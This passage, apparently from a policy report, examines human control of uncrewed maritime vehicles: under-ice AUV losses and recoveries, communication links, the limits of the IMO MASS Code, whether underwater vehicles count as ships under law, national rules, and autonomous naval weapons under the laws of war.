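Timed surfacing restores GPS and the satellite link. It works well for gliders, which are AUVs that move by sinking and rising in a zigzag and can stay at sea for months. *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders* (Darvariu, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes how software ashore directed gliders through 640 dives in the North Sea in 2025. The dives lasted about three or four hours, and after each one the glider spent roughly five to ten minutes at the surface, sending data and waiting for instructions.

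The pilots handed over control in stages. At first the software produced instructions for a "shadow" glider, which copied the real one's reports, so that pilots could check its choices without risk. Then the pilots checked the instructions and sent them to the real glider by hand. Later they let the software work alone during office hours, and finally all the time. The early stages gave them good grounds for trusting the software before they stopped approving each dive.

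Gliders didn't always receive new orders when they surfaced. In earlier trials, about 89% of transfers succeeded, and fewer did in bad weather. If a transfer fails, the glider follows its old orders, so each plan included enough backup waypoints for about a day. With four-hour dives, two failures in a row can leave a glider following orders that are 12 hours old. If failures were independent, that would happen to each glider about once a fortnight, but storms probably make them cluster.

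Two of the gliders worked near a floating wind farm, where strong tides could carry them among the turbines or into shipping lanes. The team drew a "safety polygon" around each glider's area. If a glider surfaced outside it, the software sent it back towards the centre. This correction came after surfacing, so it could not stop a glider from drifting out during a dive. One glider surfaced outside its polygon 27 times, about a fifth of its surfacings, and the other did so four times. The team's simulator predicted surfacing points with an average error of about 1.5 kilometres, so a boundary near turbines needs a margin well above that.

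### Under ice

A vehicle under an ice shelf cannot surface to report or receive orders. In early 2018, a British team sent Autosub Long Range, better known as Boaty McBoatface, beneath the Filchner Ice Shelf in Antarctica. According to Marine Technology News' *Boaty McBoatface Completes First Antarctic Mission* (2018), the vehicle spent 51 hours under the ice and travelled 108 kilometres. The team had no communication with it for 90% of its time in the water, and no detailed information about the thickness of the ice or the depth of the water beneath it.

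The operators kept control mainly by planning how the mission would end. They had chosen the route but could not direct the vehicle while it was away. After 48 hours, it was to return and circle 900 metres below the ship, where the team could contact it again. It arrived on time. The sea had frozen over, so the ship made a hole in the ice and the team guided the vehicle up through it.

The same approach failed with Ran, a seven-metre AUV that the University of Gothenburg bought with a 38 million kronor grant. Ran had previously covered 1,000 kilometres in 27 days while surveying beneath the Dotson Ice Shelf (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). In early 2024, it did not appear at its rendezvous point after the last planned dive of another Antarctic expedition. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* says the team had programmed the route in advance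 and had no continuous contact with Ran under the ice. They searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but did not find it.

The team prepared by diving near the seabed outside the ice and making the dives harder in stages. Anna Wåhlin, who led the project, said they had known that loss was a likely end for Ran. They still can't explain what went wrong. The location is also unclear. The university's account points to Thwaites Glacier, whereas the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration says Ran is very likely under the Dotson Ice Shelf.

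### When an abort makes things worse

An abort command usually makes an AUV stop its mission and float up, which is sensible in open water but can trap the vehicle under an ice shelf. An inquiry into the loss of Autosub-2 beneath the Fimbulisen, an Antarctic ice shelf, judged an abort command as likely a cause as a loss of power. The vehicle's beacon gave the team its exact location, but they could not recover it, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action*.

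Strutt (2006), in *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*, also estimated where the fault came from. The most likely source was manufacturing or assembly (52%), then maintenance (25%), design (14%) and operations (7%). These are judgements, since nobody could examine the vehicle, but they suggest that better inspection before launch would have helped more than a better link. The inquiry also criticised the design team for having no formal procedure for assessing risk.

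Even a well-chosen order may not save a vehicle. *Ocean Planet Exploration Recovery of NIPR AUV MONACA* (2026) describes a March 2026 test in which a Japanese team ran MONACA, an AUV for exploring under Antarctic ice, on four legs of 500 metres and tracked it by sound from the ship. Wind and current brought the sea ice closer than the team had expected, and MONACA came up beneath it. The team sent an acoustic order to dive, move and surface again. MONACA received the order after several attempts, but came up under ice a second time with only an hour or two of battery left. A beacon with its own power supply then sent a GPS position, which allowed the team to recover the vehicle undamaged six days after the launch.

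The MONACA team could send the vehicle commands but apparently did not know where the nearest open water was relative to it, so a drone to survey the ice might have helped them more than a faster modem.

Loss-of-contact rules let a vehicle act without an order, but they have to suit the place. A vehicle log from MBARI (2026), a marine research institute in California, shows an acoustic timeout of four hours, long enough for a vehicle moving at two knots to travel eight nautical miles. A glider log from Rutgers University (2026) gives "no comms for a while" as the reason for surfacing, which is a good rule in open water but a bad one under ice. In 1996 the AUV Theseus, on a long mission under Arctic ice, failed to find one of its homing beacons. Its fault control then parked it under the ice, according to Marine Technology Magazine (2016). Parking can give operators some chance of finding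 a vehicle if they know which beacon it missed.

### Messages, relays and docking stations

Ran's team would have known roughly when and where the trouble began if the vehicle had sent regular status messages, even short ones. *Human-Machine Interfaces for Subsea Telerobotics* describes a scheme in which an AUV sends only the data that look abnormal, and the operator then asks for a closer look or lets the mission continue. This lets a person make the few decisions that seem to need one. But the software selects what the operator sees, so a leak that it classifies as normal would go unreported.

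Abdullah and colleagues want operators to change the task as well. Their 100-bit message selects a pattern, such as a spiral or a grid search, and sets its speed, depth and size. In simulation, the AUV switched tasks in less than 50 milliseconds. The team tested hovering and depth changes in a tank and ordinary missions in open water, but tested retasking during surveys and inspections only in simulation. How often a real message would get through matters more for human control.

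A surface vessel can shorten the underwater part of the link. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes a small uncrewed boat that received an AUV's acoustic messages and passed them on by Wi-Fi. Operators could ask about the mission's progress in ordinary language, which helps because operators who misunderstand what a vehicle is doing may harm the mission. If the boat stays within a kilometre of the AUV, a question and answer take little more than a second under water. But the boat has to follow the AUV, needs supervision itself, and can't enter an ice cavity.

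Fixed equipment can help where boats cannot go. Lee, Gobat and colleagues (2024) describe a planned network of Arctic buoys and moorings whose sound signals would help gliders find their position. Gliders in Baffin Bay had already received such signals from 400 to 500 kilometres away. The long-range signals offer little or no communication, however, so operators may not know a glider's position even when the glider can calculate it. Docking stations on the seabed could pass on new instructions between trips, but *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) found no commercial ones.

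A tether gives people the most control, but it can snag and it limits where the vehicle can go. MONACA's team used one to check the vehicle in the morning, then removed the tether for the mission, which is a reasonable compromise.

### Why size matters

Navies are also developing very large unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs), such as the US Navy's Orca, for long voyages. A large hull has room for better navigation sensors, spare equipment and more computing power, which make control in advance more dependable. It does not shorten the delay in acoustic communication or greatly increase its data rate.

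A large vehicle can also do far more damage. A 50-tonne UUV at three knots has about 20,000 times the energy of a 60-kilogram glider moving at 0.3 metres a second. A glider can easily surface to restore contact, but surfacing could put a large UUV in the path of a fishing boat. Evidence that gliders can safely go hours without supervision is therefore of little use in judging very large UUVs.

### How the controls fare under the three views

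Of the controls in the table, only a tether fully satisfies people who insist that a human must be able to take over. A relay close to a slow vehicle might be enough for simple work, if the operator gets useful status messages and can order the vehicle to stop. An abort command lets the operator end the mission, but the operator often knows too little to use it well. Timed surfacing allows a takeover only at the surface. Mission plans, limits and loss-of-contact rules don't allow one at all, so on this view nobody had meaningful control of Boaty McBoatface for most of its mission, even though it returned.

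Those three forms are what supporters of control through design limits have in mind, but they aren't enough for meaningful human control. An AUV that floats up after every fault fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition under ice, because its response ignores the ice above it. Autosub 3 failed the same condition because its behaviour depended on a false position. Ran's team seems to have met the pair's other condition, tracing, since people who understood the vehicle took responsibility for sending it. Surfacing, status messages and relays strengthen this kind of control, because they let people update the plan when their reasons change.

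Albrecht and colleagues suggest relying on demonstrated safety where control is not viable. Someone who takes this approach would judge each control by whether it prevents harm. An abort command that traps vehicles would be a bad control, however much authority it gives the operator, and a tether would be worth having only if it prevented more accidents than it caused. The glider trials are encouraging on this view, but they mainly measured how efficiently the gliders travelled, not how often they endangered anyone.

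Control before launch seems sufficient for a research AUV in an empty ice cavity, because the owner bears most of any loss and can accept that risk in advance. Relying on it is much harder to defend for the hypothetical mission in *Military autonomous underwater vehicles* (Tärnholm and Liwång, 2022). A small AUV, armed in one version, travels for three weeks without human contact through narrow straits, fishing grounds and waters near a neutral country. The people it puts at risk have not agreed to that risk, and a briefing on the first day can give operators little information about where fishing boats will be on the twentieth.

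### Testing whether contact would have helped

After each mission, researchers could show operators the situations the vehicle encountered, using only information that a realistic link could have carried, and ask what they would have ordered. They should ask before revealing what the vehicle did. If the operators would rarely have ordered anything better, contact during the mission adds little. The researchers must also ask whether the order would have worked, as MONACA shows.

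A stronger test would send out pairs of similar vehicles in the same waters, one with a relay and one without. Darvariu and colleagues suggest side-by-side trials for comparing navigation software, and the method would suit this question too. Researchers would count close passes to other vessels, contact with fishing gear and time spent outside the permitted area. On some runs, in waters where the vehicles are easy to recover, they would introduce a navigation fault or block the planned route home.

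Lost vehicles bias any such study, because the worst missions leave the fewest records. When Ran was lost, the data on board were lost too. Operators could reduce this bias by fitting a recorder that detaches and floats to the surface, but under an ice shelf the ice would trap the recorder too.

If vehicles without contact did as well as those with it, even when something went wrong, control before launch would be enough for that type of vehicle in those waters. If they did worse because conditions had changed since launch, the timing of the changes would show how often the vehicle needs to report. For instance, where fishing boats typically move into an area within six hours, an AUV that reports once a day is out of contact for too long.

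## Which vehicles the maritime rules leave out

The MASS Code does not apply to underwater vehicles, so it does not determine how often an AUV should report to its operators. It also leaves out most uncrewed surface craft now in use. Whether a person must be in control of these craft depends on national rules, and often on whether the law treats them as ships.

### The limits of the MASS Code

Under chapter 2, the IMO Code applies only to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS and to their operations centres. In practice, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the same threshold. SOLAS counts most ships with no more than 12 passengers as cargo ships, so a survey ship can qualify even if it carries no cargo.

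The Code applies only if the flag State also judges that complying with other rules would be impracticable or insufficient. A State that thought SOLAS already dealt adequately with a ship's steering software could therefore choose not to apply the Code. Chapter 2 excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries (a navy's support ships) and other government ships used only for non-commercial work. For autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage, the resolution adopting the Code only invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable".

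Several of the best-known vessels in this field fall outside these limits. The Genbu and the Yara Birkeland each carry cargo between ports in a single country. The Olympia Dream Seto is a domestic passenger ferry. The Reach Remote 1 works between Britain and Norway, but at 24 metres it is almost certainly below 500 gross tonnage. The research craft in the Lake Erie collision was small and belonged to the US government. A flag State may still apply the Code to such vessels.

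Ferries are the most worrying omission. The ferry planned for Florø would normally carry passengers without a crew, yet the Code's duties on human takeover would not cover it. Starting with cargo ships is cautious because an accident usually endangers fewer people on board, but the Olympia Dream Seto already carries passengers.

Most other uncrewed craft are outside the Code because of their size or use. Caligiuri, in *A New International Legal Framework for Unmanned Maritime Vehicles?*, writes that those in operation are used mainly for marine research and military purposes. Research craft tend to be small, and the Code excludes military ships whatever their size.

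The exclusions will matter more once the rules become binding, which the IMO plans for 2032. If the mandatory code keeps the same scope, it will require owners of large cargo ships to keep someone ready to take over, but it will not cover uncrewed ferries on domestic routes.

### Whether an underwater vehicle is a ship

Other treaties may still apply to a UUV, but many of their duties apply only if it counts as a "ship" or "vessel". UNCLOS uses the two words interchangeably and defines neither.

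COLREG defines a vessel as any water craft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". A survey AUV may not meet either part of this definition, because it spends most of its time under the water and carries only its own sensors and batteries. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, doubt that the data it collects could count as cargo. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has a wider definition that includes submersibles, so a UUV might be a ship under MARPOL but not a vessel under COLREG.

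The best evidence in UNCLOS that underwater vehicles are ships is Article 20, which requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to navigate on the surface and show their flag in the territorial sea. The article appears under the heading "Rules applicable to all ships", and the duty to show a flag presupposes a nationality. Both suggest that the drafters regarded underwater vehicles as ships, though the drafters may have been thinking only of crewed craft. Puspitawati, Susanto and colleagues (2026), in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicles and the Normative Gaps of UNCLOS 1982*, read "submarines" here as military submarines and think that "underwater vehicles" may have a similar meaning.

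Veal and colleagues conclude that each flag State decides what counts as a ship. Article 91 lets States set the conditions for granting their nationality to ships, and one condition may be that the craft is a ship under national law. Veal and colleagues cite a 2009 judgment of the International Court of Justice to answer the objection that nobody foresaw UUVs in 1982. The court held that "commerce" in a nineteenth-century treaty could include tourism, because the meaning of general terms may change over time.

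National definitions vary so much that two governments could disagree about whether the same two-metre glider is a ship. Dutch law can treat almost anything built to float as a ship. German case law requires a ship to be of more than insignificant size, which might exclude the glider. The US Supreme Court asks whether a reasonable observer would think a structure was designed, to a practical degree, to carry people or things over water, and a glider would probably fail that test. British law requires the craft to be "used in navigation" but not to transport anything. In a 2002 case about an uncrewed submersible, a Canadian court held that a vessel does not need a crew on board (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025, in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*).

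Puspitawati and colleagues object that leaving the decision to flag States lets each one follow its own interests. They also argue that UNCLOS implies a master and crew on board, and cite a 1986 convention on ship registration that covers only trading vessels of at least 500 tons. The argument from that convention is weak, because the convention never entered into force and its definition applied only within the convention itself. Bartlett, in *Game of Drones*, also doubts that uncrewed craft fit the existing definitions of a vessel.

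Veal and colleagues argue persuasively that national law comes first in deciding what counts as a ship, but they go too far in saying that other States must accept the result. The word "ship" in a treaty has some ordinary meaning, and a government could hardly gain navigation rights for a drifting sensor by registering it as a ship.

If a UUV isn't a ship, it may be a "device" or "equipment", terms that UNCLOS also doesn't define. Research equipment must carry markings that show where it is registered or which international organisation owns it, and must have adequate warning signals. Veal and colleagues think a vehicle can be research equipment and also a ship while it navigates independently.

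Governments have already disagreed about whether underwater gliders are vessels. In December 2016, the Chinese navy took a US Navy glider out of the water about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The United States called it a vessel with sovereign immunity, which protects certain government ships from seizure, while China called it an unidentified device. China returned the glider, but neither side conceded the point. When Indonesia later seized a Chinese glider, China does not seem to have protested, according to The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?*, although it does protest when Indonesia detains its fishing boats. The lack of protest is consistent with the view that gliders are not ships, but China may also have wanted to avoid questions about what the glider was doing.

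### What depends on the answer

A UUV that counts as a ship needs a nationality, which it normally gets through registration. Having no crew does not necessarily prevent registration. The United Kingdom registered its first uncrewed vessel in 2017 and, according to Fletcher and colleagues, 23 in 2021. A ship also has the right of innocent passage through foreign territorial seas, whereas a UUV that isn't a ship would probably need the coastal State's permission. Either may operate on the high seas, but it is less clear that foreign warships must not interfere with a UUV that isn't a ship.

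Article 20 also has an unplanned benefit for human control. An AUV that surfaces to pass through a foreign territorial sea regains its radio link, so its operators can supervise it there. But it then travels among other vessels while barely showing above the water, much like the craft on Lake Erie.

A vehicle that counts as a ship also needs a responsible master, because Article 94 of UNCLOS requires one for each ship. A research institute with ten gliders could therefore need a master for each, although one person might fill several of the posts. Chapter V of SOLAS, on the safety of navigation, might apply too. It has no minimum tonnage, covers craft "irrespective of type and purpose" and includes the rules on manning and the master's discretion. If the gliders are only equipment, responsibility may fall on the ship that launched them. That arrangement works for an ROV on a cable, whose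 pilot is often on the same ship, but is poorly suited to a glider launched from a beach and piloted from an office for months, because no ship's master is involved.

COLREG seems to apply only on the surface, and there are no equivalent traffic rules under water. Veal and colleagues think operators still owe a general duty of care there, but courts have not worked out what it requires. Tärnholm and Liwång argue that an AUV should be able to avoid endangering other vessels and getting caught in fishing nets, whatever its legal status.

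For surface craft, Veal and colleagues derive a strict duty of human control from the rule on good seamanship. In their view, an autonomous craft complies only if remote controllers supervise it permanently and can take over at once. They compare this with a SOLAS rule that allows automatic steering only where a person can immediately return to manual steering. They argue that software at the time could not judge when safety required breaking the other collision rules. This argument will weaken as software improves, but for now their reading would impose this duty on small craft that fall outside the MASS Code.

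Salvage law depends less on whether a UUV is a ship. The 1989 Salvage Convention provides rewards for saving a vessel "or any other property in danger" at sea, so someone who recovers a drifting AUV may have a claim whether or not it counts as a ship. A glider that has surfaced to send its data is not in danger, but a fisherman who finds it may not be able to tell. The owner can refuse salvage if the refusal is reasonable, but must first know that someone has found the vehicle. A contact number on the hull and someone to answer it would prevent some disputes. Whether a UUV is a ship matters more for government vehicles, because the convention generally does not apply to State-owned vessels with sovereign immunity.

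### National rules for small craft

The United Kingdom has the clearest rules on human control of small uncrewed craft. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 705 (M) Amendment 1 Remotely operated unmanned vessels (ROUVs)* (2026) explains an exemption that lets craft from 2.5 metres to just under 4.5 metres long operate without a certificate. Under the exemption, a person must supervise each craft constantly, "with means to take control at any time". Someone must staff the control position at all times, and the master must be "readily available to take control" there.

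The conditions also require the operator to have a forward view of at least 225 degrees and to be able to monitor the full circle. The craft must not be capable of more than six knots, and it must go slowly enough that delays in the video or data do not prevent it from following the collision rules. At six knots, it travels about six metres during a two-second delay. The operations centre must also have a plan for recovering the craft after a sustained loss of control or connection.

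Human control is therefore mandatory for a three-metre survey boat operating under this exemption, whereas the MASS Code only recommends it for a container ship. The requirement suits a craft that stays within range of a good radio link, but it would rule out a small boat that crosses an ocean with long gaps in contact. Such a boat would need another route to approval.

Craft under 2.5 metres have a separate exemption that also allows autonomous operation. The notice explaining it, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 702 (M) Amendment 2 Maritime autonomous surface ships* (2026), contains no duty to supervise them, although owners must also meet the conditions in the exemption itself. Requiring less of the smallest craft makes sense because they usually do less damage, but length is a crude measure of risk, since craft of the same length can differ in weight and speed.

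Larger British workboats, up to 24 metres in load line length (a standard measure of the hull), can operate under the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Workboat Code Edition 3*. Its annex on remotely operated vessels also covers foreign vessels working from British ports while they are in British waters. The agency's *MGN 703 Information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* confirms that remote operators need the training and certificates that the code requires for crewed vessels.

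Australia instead applied its ordinary rules to uncrewed craft and then granted exemptions. *Autonomous vessels in Australia*, published by the maritime regulator AMSA, explains that the legal definitions of "vessel" are very broad, so uncrewed craft face the same survey and crewing requirements as other vessels. It mentions underwater craft among those already in use. AMSA's principles make "the owner and/or master" responsible for safety and operations and require uncrewed vessels to be as safe as crewed ones. They do not include a specific duty to supervise a craft or be able to take control of it.

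Owners can often propose an equivalent way to meet Australian construction or equipment standards, but not the crewing rules. To be exempted from those, they must show "extraordinary reasons" why the vessel cannot comply, a test poorly suited to vessels designed to have no crew. AMSA says uncrewed vessels under 12 metres also need a specific exemption from the certificate of survey. Longer autonomous vessels go through a policy for novel designs, according to WAFIC's *New policy for assessment and certification of 'novel' vessels*. *Trust and Safety* (2021) warned that relying on exemptions might not be feasible for long, because of the delays and paperwork for both operators and the regulator. AMSA said in 2022 that it was working on a new approach.

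New Zealand also uses exemptions from its crewing and watchkeeping rules, as Fletcher and colleagues describe. Norway approved the Reach Remote 1 individually. Assessing vessels one by one lets a regulator match the human control it requires to each vessel's job, but the next applicant cannot easily tell what will be enough.

### Private standards and the EU AI Act

Classification societies have filled some of the gap. Lloyd's Register, a British society, published a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017, according to Veal and colleagues. The American society ABS issued requirements for autonomous and remote-control functions in 2022. It specified that the autonomous functions "do not imply unmanned operations" and that it would consider fully autonomous and unmanned vessels case by case. A ship could therefore have approved navigation software without any general approval to sail without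 a crew aboard.

British companies also have an industry code of practice for autonomous ships. Its guidance on rescue is that operators should "make best endeavours" to inform the search and rescue authorities, which is a much smaller task than the MASS Code gives a master. Such codes can influence what a court considers reasonable care, but they bind a company only if it agrees to follow them, or if an insurer, customer or regulator insists.

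As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act does not directly require human oversight of marine equipment. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and stop them if necessary, but the Act exempts products covered by the EU's marine equipment directive from most of its requirements, as it does those covered by similar laws for cars and aircraft. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements, including human oversight, into account when it sets standards for marine equipment that uses AI as a safety component.

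The directive covers equipment on EU-flagged ships, such as radar, that international rules require flag States to approve, so it would rarely apply to an AUV's navigation software. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes managing road traffic but not shipping. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes.

The table shows how uneven the duties are.

| Vehicle | Main rules | Human control duty |
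|---|---|---|
| Cargo ship of 500 gross tonnage or more, international voyages | SOLAS, COLREG, voluntary MASS Code | A master, and operators ready to take over if the flag State applies the Code |
| Cargo ship or ferry on domestic voyages | COLREG, parts of SOLAS, national law | Varies by State; none under the MASS Code unless the State applies it |
| British remotely operated workboat, under 24 metres | Workboat Code | Remote operators with crewed-vessel qualifications |
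| British remotely operated craft, 2.5 to under 4.5 metres | National exemption | Constant supervision and means to take control at any time |
| British autonomous craft under 2.5 metres | National exemption | No supervision duty in the official notice |
| Small uncrewed vessel in Australia | Ordinary vessel rules, with exemptions | Responsible owner or master; exemptions may add conditions |
| Government research boat | COLREG if it is a vessel, the agency's own rules | None under the MASS Code |
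| ROV on a cable | Usually those of the ship that carries it | No separate international duty |
| AUV | Depends on its legal status and location | A master if it is a ship, otherwise no specific international duty |

### Proposals for closing the gaps

UNSW's *Uncharted Waters Legal Challenges of Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2025) describes a proposal to sort AUVs into tiers by function and level of autonomy, with shared definitions, registration rules and operating guidelines under UNCLOS. Shared definitions would reduce the risk that a foreign government seizes a research vehicle because it disagrees about what the vehicle is.

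Tiers based on autonomy would repeat a mistake that the IMO has just corrected for surface ships. The Japanese AUV MONACA operated on a tether in the morning and without one later the same day, so a single level of autonomy would not describe it. Tiers based on the harm a vehicle could do, and on how often its operators can reach it, would be more useful for deciding what control to require. It is also unclear who would write the guidelines. Veal and colleagues warn that regulation by the IMO could be problematic if these craft are not ships.

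Extending the MASS Code to UUVs would avoid creating a new system, but under the Code operators should always be able to take over, and the operators of a submerged AUV usually cannot. Applying this requirement literally would keep most AUVs out of the water. If governments routinely granted exemptions, they would have the same paperwork as Australia.

Veal and colleagues prefer light regulation, especially for the smallest craft. They want companies to assess risks and follow industry codes. Specific rules would come later, once dangers have appeared or become realistic. Negligence and criminal law apply in the meantime, and writing detailed rules too early could hold back useful technology. They concede that without agreed standards, a company may find it harder to show after an accident that it took proper care.

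The approach is reasonable for a glider in the open ocean, but the people harmed by the first accidents would suffer the consequences of waiting. Liability also works only if they can find the owner. If an AUV damages a seabed cable and leaves, nobody may ever find out which vehicle did it. Even light regulation therefore needs registration, identification marks and a record of where the vehicle has been.

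Puspitawati and colleagues propose agreements between neighbouring States, including regional codes of conduct. These could come sooner than a global treaty, and they would help because States do not have to accept each other's national rules. The British exemption for small craft, for instance, applies in a foreign port only if the authorities there agree. Regional agreements are probably most needed where governments suspect each other's vehicles of spying, as in the South China Sea, but they will also be hardest to reach there.

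National regulators could act first by placing the duty on whoever launches the vehicle, whether or not it is a ship. The operator would name a responsible person, declare the planned area and what the vehicle will do if contact is lost, and mark the vehicle with a staffed phone number. Small research groups might object to more paperwork, but British operators of small surface craft already submit a self-declaration with a list of hazards. With a similar form for AUVs, a fisherman who caught one in his net would at least know whom to call.

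## Whether armed vessels and underwater vehicles need a stricter standard

Warships fall outside the MASS Code, so the rules for an armed vessel without a crew come mainly from the laws of war and national weapons policy. Those rules address a different problem from navigation, where people keep control to prevent accidents. An attack is intended to destroy something, and often to kill, so the question of who decided to use a weapon arises even when it works perfectly.

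A good record proves less for a weapon than for a cargo ship. If software steers a cargo ship past 10,000 fishing boats without touching one, that is strong evidence that it can avoid them. Even if a weapon hit the right ship every time, its record would not show whether a person had judged each attack to be lawful.

A weapon is easier to control than a ship in one respect, because it can usually hold fire if its communications link fails, while a ship may have no safe place to stop. The main exception is defence against an incoming missile, when holding fire could result in the loss of the ship.

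Steering and firing are also separate functions. An armed surface vessel with a satellite link could navigate by itself while a person ashore approved each shot, so a stricter standard for the weapon need not cover the whole vessel. An armed UUV is the hard case because it usually can't send a request for approval while submerged.

### Two missions without contact

Tärnholm and Liwång imagine a war between Southland and Northland, with neutral Eastland nearby, and describe two missions that each last three weeks without human contact. In the first, a small unarmed AUV travels from Southland to a Northland harbour, records which ships come and go, and returns with the information. In the second, an armed AUV makes the same journey, attacks designated ships entering or leaving the harbour, and reports whether it succeeded.

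The armed and unarmed vehicles both must navigate well enough to stay out of neutral waters and a demilitarised zone. But the unarmed vehicle only wastes a mission if it goes to the wrong harbour, while the armed one may sink the wrong ship there. For the unarmed AUV, Tärnholm and Liwång think control mainly helps the mission succeed, since a small vehicle can do little harm. For the armed one, the main issue is which decisions about targets the vehicle is allowed to make.

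They compare the armed AUV with a torpedo, which is also uncrewed and cannot be recalled once launched. The people who fire a torpedo decide on the attack and weigh its consequences beforehand, whereas the AUV may select a target based on what it has sensed. They also say that a long delay between launch and attack could make such a weapon more controversial and harder to call off. For instance, if the two countries agreed a ceasefire on the tenth day, Southland could not communicate this to the vehicle.

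The study draws on the ethicists Robert Sparrow and George Lucas, who suggest that telling military from civilian targets may be easier at sea than elsewhere, because there are fewer possible targets and sonar can often distinguish warships from civilian vessels. They also list cases that remain hard, such as a neutral country's warship, a crew trying to surrender, or a merchant ship carrying enemy troops. The imagined route runs through busy straits and fishing grounds, so their reasons for optimism are little help here.

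Tärnholm and Liwång complain that people tend to judge a new machine by its worst-case performance but a human by expected performance. They want navies to use unarmed vehicles first and learn how reliable those are. That is sensible for navigation and endurance, but even years of surveillance missions would reveal little about whether a vehicle could recognise a surrender.

### Whether the law already requires a person to decide

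Three rules of the laws of war matter most. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions* are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians.

Those who argue that these rules already require human control start from the fact that the rules bind people. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and an attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Protocol's rules on attacks mainly protect people and objects on land, but the San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement by experts of the law of war at sea, contains similar duties. A person cannot call off an attack on a non-military target without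 knowing what the weapon is about to hit. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where.

Those who think existing law is enough can reply that it requires only feasible precautions. A submarine commander can't recall an unguided torpedo either, and the law has never banned torpedoes for that reason. Commanders comply by launching only at a time and place, and against a target, for which they can expect the weapon to act lawfully. In September 2026 Russia told other governments that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It also called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each State to choose the form of that control. The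 statement appears in an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The reply works well for a torpedo that runs for a few minutes, but it gets weaker as the delay grows, because the commander's assessment goes out of date. Existing law therefore seems to limit how long a weapon may act on one human judgement, without requiring a person to approve the attack at the last moment. On that reading, the armed three-week mission would be unlawful unless the vehicle itself could reliably recognise protected ships and changed circumstances, but a short mission in empty water might be lawful.

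A new treaty would not remove every disagreement. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, UNIDIR, 2026) notes that many disputes about autonomous weapons are older disputes about the laws of war. It gives governments imaginary cases to work through, including 11 naval ones set in a war between two States, and deliberately offers no legal conclusions.

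If a navy uses an autonomous weapon against a submarine near a fibre-optic cable that serves several neutral countries, the weapon might attack a maintenance submersible by mistake, or cut the cable while attacking the submarine. A person approving the attack from the same sonar data might make the same mistakes, so human approval helps only if that person has information the weapon lacks, such as the cable company's repair schedule.

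In another case, two submarines hunt each other beneath an area that merchant ships may be crossing. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon could recognise a surrender or help survivors. The Second Geneva Convention requires parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. A small UUV can't take anyone aboard. It could surface and report where the survivors are, but the signal would reveal its position, and a navy may not accept that.

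### What governments have agreed

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group worked on the elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair told a United Nations meeting the following week that the elements include a definition, prohibitions based on the laws of war, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability.

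The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the group's last day that whether a weapon meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have picked, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. By that distinction, a torpedo fired at one particular frigate would probably fall outside the definition, while a UUV waiting for any frigate of a certain type would fall inside it. The "designated ships" in the two-mission study could be either a specific group or a class.

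The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on the group's July draft, which prohibited using autonomous weapons where their effects could not "be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit targets to those that are military by nature, such as warships, and exclude those that are military only because of their current use. The ICRC's example of the latter is a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service. A UUV that received its orders a week earlier would face the same problem with a merchant ship that has since unloaded its ammunition.

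Even the ICRC's proposals would let an autonomous weapon attack a crewed warship in some circumstances, because a warship is an object rather than a person. The sailors would still die because a machine selected their ship, which would not satisfy people who object to such weapons on grounds of human dignity.

The consensus is also weaker than it looks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft that went out on 3 September, the day before adoption. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had gone. Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control. It also read the text as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. The report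 is therefore good evidence that governments accept some human control over weapons, but poor evidence of an emerging rule that a person must approve each attack.

Pressure for a treaty had been growing. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigning organisations, counted more than 70 States ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In October, 163 States in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

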